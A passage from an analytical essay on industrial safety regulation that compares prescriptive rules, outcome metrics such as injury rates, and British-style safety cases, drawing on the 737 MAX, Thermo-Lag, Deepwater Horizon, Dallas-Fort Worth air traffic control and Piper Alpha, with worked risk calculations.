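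A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about 12 minutes after take-off in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX about six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected a single faulty sensor had made MCAS force the planes' noses down. The FAA (2022) later listed MCAS's reliance on one sensor as a safety issue, along with its ability to repeat its commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser.

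The MAX counted as a changed version of an existing aircraft, so Boeing had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. Because the sensor was the same as on the previous model and MCAS did not affect it, Boeing did not reassess it, even though the sensor now affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft, and recommended extending it to "areas affecting a change".

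Boeing also had to classify each possible failure by how serious its effects would be, since more serious failures must be rarer. It classified the loss of MCAS as minor, with a permitted probability of one in 1,000. For another MCAS failure, which it classified as hazardous, the limit was one in 10 million. Boeing met this limit partly by assuming that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres only one time in 1,000:

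1/1,000 (flight condition) × 1/10,000 (system failure) = 1/10,000,000

This made the reliability requirement for the system itself 1,000 times less strict. The review team said this was not a standard industry approach, and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. Both crashes happened within minutes of take-off, which suggests an MCAS failure could be deadly without any rare flight condition.

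Boeing's analysis also depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance for test flights often assumed one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. If the pilot took eight seconds, it would move more than 2 degrees.

The review team found no studies that supported the four-second assumption. The reaction time came from guidance that dates from 1968 or earlier, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. A NASA study found that airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem. Boeing could therefore follow official guidance and still rely on a false assumption.

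### Who reviewed MCAS

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to engineers employed by manufacturers. On the MAX, it delegated a high percentage of approvals to Boeing's staff. An FAA office in Seattle kept some decisions and supervised the rest. The review team accepted delegation in principle, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The team also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA.

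The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but details reached separate groups in fragments. Boeing originally designed the software for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing it extended MCAS to low speeds and made a fairly mild system much more aggressive, but it did not consistently update the safety assessments. The description of MCAS also disappeared from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of how it worked. The review team believed that fully informed FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

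The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reached a harsher verdict in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority's staff. In announcing it, the committee blamed the crashes on faulty engineering assumptions, a lack of openness from Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The report called the aircraft "demonstratively unsafe" although the FAA had found it compliant, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*. The committee's chairman called it "mind-boggling" that the aircraft could be both compliant and unsafe, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

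It is less surprising if "compliant" means only that the FAA had accepted Boeing's classifications. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to recheck whether the aircraft met three of its standards, including the one on stalls, in which a wing loses lift because the nose is too high. The team thought MCAS and related functions might count as a system for identifying stalls. Under the accepted guidance, a single failure must not trigger such a system by mistake, but a single failure could trigger the MAX's. A newer standard also required manufacturers to show that trained crews could safely use cockpit equipment. MCAS was never tested against that standard because Boeing did not identify it as subject to it.

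The rules for the MAX were partly outdated, but suitable rules also existed and were not applied to MCAS because of its favourable classification. Some of this was probably gaming. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reported the committee's finding that Boeing presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system to ease certification. The technical review described fragmented work and outdated assumptions, but no intent to deceive. Neglect could explain the failure to update the safety assessments.

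A safety case might not have helped, because the MAX already had something similar. Boeing's system safety assessment identified failures, estimated their probabilities and argued that the risks were acceptable. In a longer argument, the same engineers could have repeated their mistakes about pilots. Catching those mistakes would have required an independent reader to ask what would happen if the sensor failed and the pilot reacted slowly.

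The danger showed up in the results only when an aircraft crashed. After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for a runaway stabiliser but let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash.

### Thermo-Lag: a fire test that nobody repeated

A nuclear reactor has duplicate electrical circuits for shutting it down safely, so that a fire in one set leaves the other working. Where both sets run through the same fire zone, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules require protection. Many plants wrapped their cables in Thermo-Lag 330-1, a fire-resistant material that NRC staff had reviewed and accepted, to form barriers rated to last one or three hours.

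The approval came into doubt when Gulf States Utilities, a power company, ran its own fire tests of Thermo-Lag on wide aluminium cable trays and the barriers failed. The NRC alerted the industry in August 1991, and in December it reported faults in the manufacturer's installation instructions. An NRC review team visited five sites and decided that the problems were not an immediate safety concern, but that plants should be required to confirm that their barriers met the regulations. In June 1992 another power company, TU Electric, ran full-scale tests for its Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The NRC (1992) told plants that these tests raised doubts about whether Thermo-Lag could work as a one-hour barrier.

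The NRC's Inspector General investigated why the staff had accepted the material. According to *NRC criticized for cool response to hot fire-barrier issue*, an article in the trade magazine ENR, the Inspector General found the agency's response to the problem deficient. *Planned Actions to Address the Issues* (1992), an internal memorandum, records that the NRC's commissioners then told their staff to address the original review's failure to identify the defects and the agency's poor reaction to later warnings. The second failure is more worrying because, while any reviewer can miss a bad test report, here the approval still stood after contrary evidence had arrived.

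Visits to the plants could not settle the matter, because inspectors could see that a barrier was present but not how long it would survive a fire, which is what the rule is about. In one cable room, NRC inspectors could not tell whether the material was thick enough without cutting into it or reading more of the plant's documents. Adding more Thermo-Lag everywhere was not a safe solution, because too much could undermine the calculations for how much current the cables could carry and how they would behave in an earthquake.

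Repairs took years. Meanwhile, plants compensated with measures such as patrols to watch for fires. In April 1994 the NRC acknowledged that questions about combustibility, cable ratings and earthquakes were still open (NRC, 1994). In October 1996 the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power, reported in an announcement of a proposed fine that 46 plants still had the barriers (NIRS, 1996). The owner of the Crystal River plant in Florida was still revising its schedule for fire-protection work in 1998, according to another NIRS document.

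The NRC proposed a $900,000 fine against the manufacturer and its owner, alleging nine violations in which they deliberately supplied inaccurate or incomplete information about how the barrier performed. The evidence that barriers failed does not depend on whether these allegations are true. If the NRC was right, the supplier committed fraud, while the plants that bought the material may have been at fault only for trusting an approved product.

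The rule was in force and required the right thing, but the evidence of compliance was weak. Because dozens of plants relied on the same material, one mistaken acceptance did far more damage than a mistake about a single plant would have.

Neither outcome metrics nor a safety case would clearly have worked better. Outcome metrics would have revealed little, because a plant can run for decades without a fire severe enough to test its barriers. A safety case could have cited the same test results, and an assessor who trusted them would have accepted the same barrier. A customer discovered the defect by exposing the product to fire. The NRC could have required an independent laboratory to do the same before it accepted the material.

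## Outcome metrics: why a good record can hide a high risk

The rules failed to prevent danger at Macondo, on the 737 MAX and in the nuclear plants that used Thermo-Lag because officials accepted a request, a label or a test report. A regulator that judges operators by results has to take less on trust. If it can see every crash or spill itself, no operator can persuade it to count fewer.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, an earlier chapter of the 2018 report, gives other reasons to regulate results. One is that results are closer to the harm the public worries about. A limit on the oil in a platform's discharges protects the sea more directly than an order to install a particular separator. Operators can also adopt a better method as soon as they find one, without asking for an exemption. American fuel-economy rules, for example, set an average for each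 carmaker's fleet and let the company decide how heavy, powerful or streamlined to make its cars.

Airliner crashes suit this form of regulation very well. An airline cannot hide a crash or reclassify it, and there are enough flights for the number of crashes to show whether the risk has changed. At the worldwide rate of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, 30 million flights would produce 10 to 12 fatal crashes on average. If the average were 11, chance alone would produce 20 or more only about one time in 100, so regulators who saw 20 would have good reason to think that flying had become more dangerous.

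The count is much less informative about a single airline. One that makes 100,000 flights a year would have a fatal crash every 25 to 30 years on average. An airline twice as dangerous would still have a roughly even chance of going a decade without one.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose an offshore rig has a probability *p* of a blowout each year, independent of other years. Its chance of going *n* years without a blowout is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

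| Yearly risk of a blowout | Chance of 7 clean years | Chance of 30 clean years | Clean years needed to rule out this risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.3% | 97.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100 | 93.2% | 74.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 10 | 47.8% | 4.2% | 29 |

The last column uses 95 percent confidence, so a rig with the stated risk would have less than a 5 percent chance of going that long without a blowout. A rig would need about 300 years without a blowout to show that its yearly risk is below 1 in 100, and no rig lasts that long.

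Even if every operator were honest, a regulator that licensed every rig with seven clean years would pass 93.2 percent of rigs with a 1-in-100 annual risk. If 10 percent of all rigs were that dangerous and the rest had an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, 9.4 percent of the licensed rigs would still be dangerous, so the test would have achieved almost nothing.

A blowout, however, is strong evidence that a rig is dangerous, because it is ten times as likely on the dangerous rig as on the safer one. But this evidence comes too late for the regulator to prevent the disaster.

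Clean records mislead operators too. The National Academies point out that firms may underestimate their liability for an accident because they do not believe it will happen. A manager who has run a 1-in-100 rig for seven years will usually have seen nothing to change that belief.

Combining the records of many rigs gives an answer sooner, but only about their average risk. About 60 mobile drilling rigs were working in the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, according to the Transportation Research Board. A fleet of that size accumulates 300 rig-years in five years. If every rig had a 1 in 100 risk of a blowout each year, the fleet would have only a 5 percent chance of going five years without one. But if five rigs had that risk and the other 55 had a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 59 percent. A clean fleet record therefore suggests that the average risk is low, but it could easily hide the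 five rigs that most need attention.

One accident can also dominate an industry's figures. US offshore incidents killed nearly four people a year on average from 2009 to 2016, and the Deepwater Horizon accounts for about a third of those deaths. The British sector's average of about 0.7 deaths a year from 2007 to 2015 isn't directly comparable, because it excludes helicopter crashes and the American figure includes them.

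### What injury rates measure

Because disasters are rare, companies and regulators often count ordinary injuries instead. The usual American measure is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of work-related injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid for every 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A death and a cut finger that needs stitches each count as one incident.

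*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) treats each hour of work as an independent trial with a tiny chance of injury, and calculates the range of true injury rates that would fit a given record. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.0, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but chance could easily produce that change. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time workers for a year.

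They then analysed 15 years of monthly injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies. For each company, they fitted several statistical models to past rates and tested how well the best one predicted later rates. They concluded that the rate is "96% to 98% random" and that useful predictions require more than 100 months of data. They also found no association between injury rates and deaths. This contradicts a long-standing assumption in the safety profession, dating back to Herbert Heinrich's "safety pyramid", that minor and fatal injuries occur in fixed proportions and share the same causes.

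The percentages mean that the best model predicted the observed rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, not that chance explains 96 to 98 percent of the differences between companies. Hallowell and colleagues do not say in the article how close a prediction had to be to count as correct.

The amount of data is also doubtful. The article gives a total of 3.26 trillion hours, which would require each of the ten companies to employ about 11 million full-time workers for 15 years. If the true figure is 3.26 billion, the average company had about 11,000 workers, which is plausible. At a typical death rate for American construction, about 10 per 100,000 workers a year, the data would then include only about 160 deaths, which would make a real but modest link between injuries and deaths hard to detect.

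The confidence interval calculations do not depend on these data, and they show that the injury rate is more useful than the article's title suggests. With 10 million hours, about a year's work for 5,000 people, a rate of 1.0 has an interval of 0.76 to 1.32, and a rate of 2.0 has an interval of 1.64 to 2.43. A large company can therefore tell within a year that it injures twice as many people as a rival of the same size, but the comparison is nearly worthless for a small contractor.

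### Texas City: a precise answer to the wrong question

Even an accurate injury rate may be a poor measure of explosion risk. Most recorded injuries come from slips, falls and dropped objects. Explosions and large leaks come from failures of equipment, maintenance or design, and engineers call the prevention of these failures *process safety*. A company can prevent many injuries with gloves, handrails and tidy floors and still let its pressure vessels corrode.

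On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured about 180. According to an assessment from shortly before the explosion, the refinery's early injury figures were so good that its safety record for 2005 "may be the best ever". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) quotes this assessment in a discussion of earlier accidents.

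BP then set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), under former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its five American refineries. The panel is best known for finding that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. It also warned that time without an accident can make people complacent, because they forget what their safety systems are for and come to accept small departures from procedure.

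Companies other than BP also had low injury rates before serious accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists a Valero refinery in 2007 and a Bayer pesticide plant in 2008. In 2010 a trade association gave two refineries safety awards for their injury records. One, owned by CITGO, had a major fire and a release of hydrofluoric acid the year before. At the other, owned by Tesoro, an explosion killed seven workers a few weeks after the award.

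The Board's list shows that a low injury rate does not guarantee safety, and that people who should have known better treated it as a guarantee. They included the American regulators of workplace safety and offshore drilling, who tended to rely on injury figures. The list cannot show that plants with low rates are at least as likely to explode as other plants, because the Board investigates accidents, and many plants that never exploded probably had low rates too.

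Counting injuries may not even protect workers from the worst ordinary accidents. *Beyond TRIR* (Master, 2026) reports that the building contractor Suffolk had its lowest injury rate ever in 2025. Across the construction industry, however, serious injuries and deaths have stayed level or risen while the overall injury rate has fallen.

### Deepwater Horizon: bonuses for the best year in safety

By April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without a lost-time injury, meaning an injury that keeps someone off work. Executives were touring the rig on the day of the blowout, partly to celebrate that record. They also discussed what the crew could learn from an injury on another rig.

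Transocean, the rig's owner, based part of its senior managers' bonuses on such figures. Under the plan in its 2009 annual report, safety determined 20 percent of the bonuses, financial results 70 percent and the construction of new rigs 10 percent. The safety part combined the injury rate with a score for how badly each incident could have hurt someone and a count of dangerous dropped objects, but it included no measure specifically for blowouts.

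In 2010, the year of the disaster, Transocean's injury rate was 0.74, compared with 0.85 for the first ten months of 2009. The bonus formula produced a safety payout of 115 percent of target, and the company called 2010 its "best year in safety". Because of the deaths, a committee of directors set the part based on the injury rate to zero, which cut the safety payout to 67.4 percent. If the 2009 weights still applied, this cost the executives about 9.5 percent of their total target bonus. After a public outcry, the executives gave their safety bonuses to the families of the 11 men.

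The injury rate could have produced this result even if it was accurate. In a company whose staff work 40 million hours a year, 11 deaths raise the rate by about 0.06, as much as 11 cut fingers that need stitches. A blowout that destroyed a rig without hurting anybody would not raise it at all.

The figures also drew managers' attention away from the well. BP's 2009 scorecard for the Gulf of Mexico reported no deaths and no BP employees off work because of injury. It had lines for overdue inspections and for completed assessments of major-accident risk, but no numbers beside them. It had no line for *kicks*, which are unexpected flows of oil, gas or water into a well and can be the first stage of a blowout.

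BP staff connected with the well had performance contracts that included injury rates, and senior managers' contracts also set cost-cutting targets. BP's vice president for drilling told investigators that his contract included no process-safety goals to balance these. The same imbalance can arise under a goal-setting regime. In 2012 and 2013, auditors from several North Sea countries found that companies measured drilling mainly by speed and efficiency, often with penalties for delay and little or no mention of well control.

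Transocean also tried to collect warnings before anyone was hurt. Every crew member had to hand in a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. Some hesitated to report problems because they feared punishment, and workers told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they had seen people lose their jobs over a card. Others filled in trivial cards to meet the daily quota. Safety meetings on the rig focused more on how many cards the crew had submitted than on their contents. The number of cards could therefore rise while the company learned less about the dangers on board.

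Official injury records have similar weaknesses. BCSP's *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation* cites a 2017 evaluation that put the possible error rate in American injury reporting as high as 66 percent. Some of those errors may be unintentional, but they still mislead a regulator that relies on the totals.

### The case for precursor indicators

A defender of metrics can accept all this and propose precursor indicators, such as leak counts, instead. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board recommended a standard set of them, and the American Petroleum Institute published one for refineries and petrochemical plants in April 2010, the same month as the Macondo blowout.

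The standard has four tiers. The top tier covers leaks with the most serious results, such as a death or a large fire, and the second covers smaller leaks. The third counts the times a plant exceeded its limits and a safety system had to respond, such as by opening a relief valve. The lowest tier tracks the condition of the barriers and their management, using figures such as the number of overdue inspections.

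Counting precursor events solves the problem of rarity. An installation that averages 20 precursor events a year has only about a 1 percent chance of recording ten or fewer, so one year's data can distinguish it from an installation that averages ten. But the count is useful only if operators report it honestly and the events are related to the disaster.

### Dallas-Fort Worth: errors under another name

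An obvious precursor indicator in air traffic control is the *operational error*, in which a controller lets aircraft get too close together. Near an airport, this usually means they are both less than 3 miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically, with a small tolerance. Operational errors are much more common than collisions, and radar records them.

The FAA centre that guides aircraft to and from Dallas-Fort Worth undercounted its errors in two ways. From 1996 a manager had his supervisors take controllers' word for whether they had made an error instead of replaying the radar. The Transportation Department's inspector general exposed this practice in 2005, and the centre then appeared to start investigating suspected errors properly.

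After whistleblowers complained, the inspector general's office carried out a second investigation and found that managers had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007 (Scovel, 2008, *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON*). The managers blamed pilots for 39 of the events and recorded the other 23 as "non-events". The 62 events included 52 operational errors, 15 of them in the two most serious categories, and ten cases of aircraft entering another controller's airspace without proper coordination.

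The managers chose the evidence that suited them. The centre had three radar sensors, whose readings for the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often used a sensor that showed enough distance between the aircraft and ignored the one the controller had been watching. In other cases they closed the file because pilots and controllers had coordinated, although the recordings showed that they had done so only after the aircraft came too close.

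A comparison with similar centres made it hard to believe that the misclassifications at Dallas-Fort Worth were honest mistakes. Over four and a half months in 2007, 8 of the 32 incidents (25 percent) that it blamed on pilots were controllers' errors. At the other centres, the figure was 14 out of 533, or about 3 percent. At that rate, Dallas-Fort Worth would have had about one misclassified incident.

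Scovel found compelling evidence that the misclassification was deliberate but could not establish why the managers did it. Two of them said they saw it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. Pay is an unlikely explanation, because reducing errors was only one of 30 national targets that affected raises, and this was one of more than 125 centres. But in August 2007, while the investigation was still under way, the centre won a regional award partly for its low number of errors. People may manipulate a metric to protect colleagues or a reputation, so removing the financial incentive will not always stop them.

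The FAA also failed to check on the centre. After the first scandal it had promised two years of surprise visits, but it stopped them in June 2005 and asked the centre to assess itself. The centre reported "100% compliance". The centre's quality manager answered to the managers whose figures he was supposed to question. Investigators uncovered the truth by bringing in experienced controllers and going through hundreds of hours of recordings.

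Meanwhile the accident record looked excellent. The airport had gone more than ten years without a serious accident, and nobody had ever attributed an accident there to one of its controllers. A regulator would have found nothing wrong in the crash record, and the figures for the precursor were false. Scovel recommended removing quality staff from local managers' control and speeding up the introduction of software that detects close approaches automatically. Dallas-Fort Worth already had the equipment, because the FAA had tested the software there. Automatic counting would make it much harder to continue the old practice of not looking for close approaches, although someone would still have to decide whether the controller or the pilot was at fault.

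### Davis-Besse: green indicators and a hole in the reactor

Indicators that nobody has manipulated can also miss a danger. In 2000 the NRC began grading American reactors on published indicators, such as unplanned shutdowns, the availability of safety systems and leaks of cooling water. A green grade meant the plant needed no extra attention. In early 2002 the indicators for Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, were green.

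That March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered a cavity about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the water, which was at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its coolant.

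The leak was too slow to affect the grades. Davis-Besse's licence allowed it to lose up to one gallon a minute from unidentified leaks, and the plant stayed well below that. Boric acid had built up on the lid for years, and rust particles kept clogging the filters of the plant's radiation monitors. These were better clues, but no indicator covered them, and connecting them took some knowledge of corrosion. People who design indicators have to guess how the next disaster will begin, just as the writers of prescriptive rules do.

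### Why precursors make poor legal limits

The National Academies thought precursor data were too loosely tied to major accidents to be used for enforceable limits. They still wanted regulators and industry to work together to collect the data, so that regulators could monitor the effects of their interventions and operators could judge their own programmes.

The same data can be good enough for one purpose and not for the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 of 1,000 installations are dangerous, and in a given year 60 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the safe ones exceed a limit on gas leaks. If the regulator fines every installation over the limit, it will punish 60 dangerous installations and 270 safe ones, so more than four fifths of the fines will fall on safe installations. The other 40 dangerous ones will not be fined. A looser limit would spare more of the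 safe installations but let more of the dangerous ones through.

If the regulator instead uses the count to decide where to send its inspectors, 18 percent of the installations over the limit will be dangerous, compared with 6 percent of the rest. The count therefore helps inspectors find dangerous installations, and visiting a safe one does little harm. The Transportation Research Board describes a similar pilot programme by the US offshore regulator to inspect installations more often and more intensively if they have had many incidents or violations, or have risky features such as great size.

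Enforcement would also weaken the correlation, as Campbell's law predicts. An operator has more reason to underreport leaks if each one brings a fine than if it brings an extra inspection. The effect also depends on the indicator. Large leaks are hard to hide and mean much the same at every plant, but they are rare. Failures of barriers and procedures provide earlier and more frequent warnings, but each company counts them itself, using its own definitions.

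A British industry group ran into this difficulty when adapting the four tiers to oil wells. For the third tier, it considered counting how often a well lost one of its two barriers or a company granted a dispensation from its technical standards. Both measures would have been relevant at Macondo. But a legal limit on dispensations would be easy to game, because a company could loosen its standards until it no longer needed dispensations. For the lowest tier, the group proposed only general areas to watch, because organisations are harder to test than equipment.

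Steven Newman, Transocean's president, saw some of these problems about eight months before the blowout. In an email to senior managers, he complained that the company's supposed early warnings were just counts of incidents and had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". He suggested asking each rig manager how many tasks the crew had begun without first discussing the hazards. He expected them all to answer zero, and he wanted to ask next how they knew, because they could answer that properly only by going out on deck to look. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board adds that even a completed discussion does not prove that the crew understood the danger. To find out, somebody would have to read the plans and talk to the people about to do the work.

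## How a safety case works and why it might resist gaming

Under a safety case regime, somebody has to read the operator's plans before the work starts. The practice began in Britain's nuclear industry, where every plant needs a licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of the licence, according to *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* (Wilkinson, 2002). From 1984, operators of chemical plants on land also had to send the regulator a safety report, but the report only had to supply information. Operators of offshore oil platforms had no such duty until after a fire destroyed a platform.

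### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform Piper Alpha tried to restart a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know its pressure safety valve was missing. The cover fitted in its place leaked, and the escaping condensate, a light, very flammable liquid, exploded. The blast knocked out the main power supply and the control room, and larger explosions and fires followed. The disaster killed 167 men. Many of them had stayed in the living quarters, where nobody made a systematic attempt to lead them out. Most of the 61 survivors climbed down ropes or hoses or jumped into the sea.

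Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, traced the leak to a poor handover between shifts and a failure of the permit-to-work system, the paperwork meant to stop one job from endangering another. He also criticized the government's inspectors, who had visited in June 1987 and June 1988 and missed clear and easily discovered faults. Vielvoye (1990), reporting on the inquiry for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes his view that the visits were "superficial to the point of being little use" as a test of safety.

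Cullen thought the rules were part of the problem. Many of them imposed solutions instead of objectives and had fallen behind the technology, and he saw a danger that operators would put compliance ahead of wider safety. He still wanted detailed rules in some areas.

Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against prescriptive rules than this suggests, because few inspectors were enforcing them. In the parliamentary debate on the report (Hansard, 1990), the opposition MP Frank Dobson said that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. The minister did not dispute the figure, but replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. Cullen doubted that more visits of the same kind would have been enough. Inspectors sampled the condition of the platform, and he questioned whether that could ever show how well an operator managed safety.

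The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. It moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, and made the first offshore safety case regulations in November 1992. According to HSE, they took effect on 31 May 1993. Barrell, who ran HSE's new offshore division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that the regulator's offshore budget was due to rise from £13 million to £35 million in four years. Any later improvement in safety may therefore be due as much to the extra money as to the safety cases.

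### One hazard, argued and attacked

In its 2022 guidance for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets operators choose the format of a safety case but expects a clear trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". A *claim* is a statement that must be true for the system to be safe. *Evidence*, such as a test result, supports the claim, and the *argument* explains why the evidence is enough. The *context* sets out the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

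One danger on a rig is that gas reaches the living quarters, where the crew gathers in an emergency. Natural gas needs a concentration of about 5 percent in air to burn, but all other figures in this example are invented. The rig has 60 people on board, and a leak surrounds the quarters for an hour with air containing 10 percent gas. The operator claims that the gas inside will stay below 5 percent for that hour. It argues that gas can enter only through the ventilation ducts or small gaps in the walls, and that it has dealt with both.

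| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Detectors notice gas at the air intakes within 10 seconds | Monthly tests with sample gas |
| The fans stop and dampers (shutters in the ducts) close within another 10 seconds | 50 successful test closures |
| With the dampers shut, outside air enters at only 0.1 air changes an hour | A pressure test of the quarters |

If the outside air contains a share *G* of gas and enters at a rate of *r* air changes an hour, the share inside after *t* hours, starting from clean air, is:

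*G* × (1 − e^(−*rt*))

Suppose the fans normally supply six air changes an hour. In the 20 seconds before the dampers close, they raise the gas level to about 0.3 percent. An hour later it is about 1.2 percent, well below the limit.

A critic now points out that the crew ran all 50 closure tests on main power, which Piper Alpha lost in its first explosion. If the dampers need that power to close, they will stay open in the kind of accident they are meant for. The fans would stop too, but wind could still push air through the open ducts. At two air changes an hour, the gas would reach 5 percent in about 21 minutes. The operator repairs the case by fitting dampers that electricity holds open and a spring closes, and by repeating the tests with the power cut.

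The other defeater concerns the argument, which leaves out a third way for gas to get in. People have to open the doors to reach the quarters, but the operator ran its pressure test with the doors shut. If 60 people arriving over 15 minutes raise the inflow to four air changes an hour, the gas reaches 6.4 percent and the claim is false. So the operator builds an airlock and measures the inflow during a full drill. If the drill shows 0.6 air changes an hour, the gas level after an hour is about 2.3 percent.

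Both defeaters could exist even if the test certificates were genuine. To find them, a reader had to know how the dampers got their power and to picture the crew running for shelter. The repaired case also has weak points: somebody might wedge both airlock doors open, and it does not cover smoke. In *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* (2006), HSE asks operators to consider such problems, including what happens if the ventilation shuts down late or not at all, and whether the initial accident might disable emergency equipment.

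### ALARP and fixed limits

In Britain, an operator that met the 5 percent limit would still have to reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if it shows that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

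According to HSE's 2006 principles, the offshore industry typically treated a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death for an individual as the most it could tolerate, whatever the cost of reducing it. Below that limit, HSE valued preventing one death at £1 million and expected companies to multiply this figure by at least six when comparing costs and benefits.

Suppose the airlock lowers the yearly chance of an accident that kills 20 people by 1 in 10,000, and that the rig will operate for 20 years. On average it would prevent 0.04 deaths:

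20 deaths × 1/10,000 a year × 20 years = 0.04

At £6 million per death prevented, the operator should be willing to pay up to £240,000, so it must fit an airlock that costs £150,000. Without the factor of six, the threshold would be £40,000 and the operator could refuse to fit it. If the law set only a fixed limit of 1 in 1,000, an operator whose workers faced a risk of 1 in 2,000 could also refuse, however cheap the airlock was. The duty also changes over time, because a precaution that costs too much today may become reasonable when its price falls.

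ALARP does not guarantee a low risk, though. If every further precaution is extremely expensive, the risk can lawfully stay just below the fixed limit, so the British regime needs that limit as well.

The calculation is also easy to manipulate. If the operator estimates that the airlock lowers the yearly chance by 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the threshold drops to £24,000 and the operator drops the airlock from the plans. Nobody could tell from experience which estimate was right. Wilkinson describes a gas platform whose main export pipeline ran through a corridor beside the living quarters. The operator's risk figures appeared to show that no changes were needed, but engineering practice supported several improvements. The platform eventually got stronger blast walls, better pipe supports and an automatic system for releasing gas pressure. HSE now asks its assessors to be especially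 careful with figures used to justify doing nothing.

### From submission to revision

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator of a production platform writes the case and must submit it at least six months before starting up. The owner of a mobile drilling rig must write the case and submit it three months before bringing the rig in to work.

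Both must also arrange for a *verifier*, a competent person with no responsibility for the equipment, to examine the parts of the installation on which safety depends. The verifier reports to the operator, not to the regulator. The operator must record any reservations the verifier has and consider them before declaring the equipment suitable.

The regulator can ask for more information, demand changes or keep the installation shut by refusing to accept the case. If it later decides that the controls are inadequate, it can prohibit operation. It can also order a revision, giving its reasons and allowing at least 28 days, and suspend the case if the revision is not good enough.

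HSE's guidance to inspectors on the previous version, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, states that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe", only that the document contains a reasoned case. To "demonstrate" something is to show it, not to prove it. HSE tells inspectors to rely on professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny", and says that acceptance doesn't involve verifying what the operator has written. Wilkinson, writing a few years earlier as an Australian official familiar with the British system, gives a more reassuring account. He says regulators checked a great deal on new installations before acceptance, but left much of the checking on others until afterwards. Under either account, regulators can accept a case that describes equipment no official has seen.

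Once the regulator accepts the safety case, the operator commits an offence if it does not follow the safety procedures described in it. The operator has a defence if it can show, for example, that following them would have been unsafe and there was no time to revise the case. It also still has a general duty to reduce risk, so it cannot defend a missing precaution just by pointing out that the regulator never asked for one.

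The operator must review the whole case at least every five years, and whenever the regulator tells it to. It must revise the case when it makes a material change to the installation, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. Under a separate procedure for work on a well, the operator usually notifies the regulator 21 days in advance, reports material changes as soon as practicable with an independent examiner's comments, and may not begin if the regulator objects. At Macondo, this procedure would have shown BP's repeated changes of plan to the examiner and the regulator, both outside the drilling team, although they might have had very little time to read them.

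### Why a safety case might be hard to game

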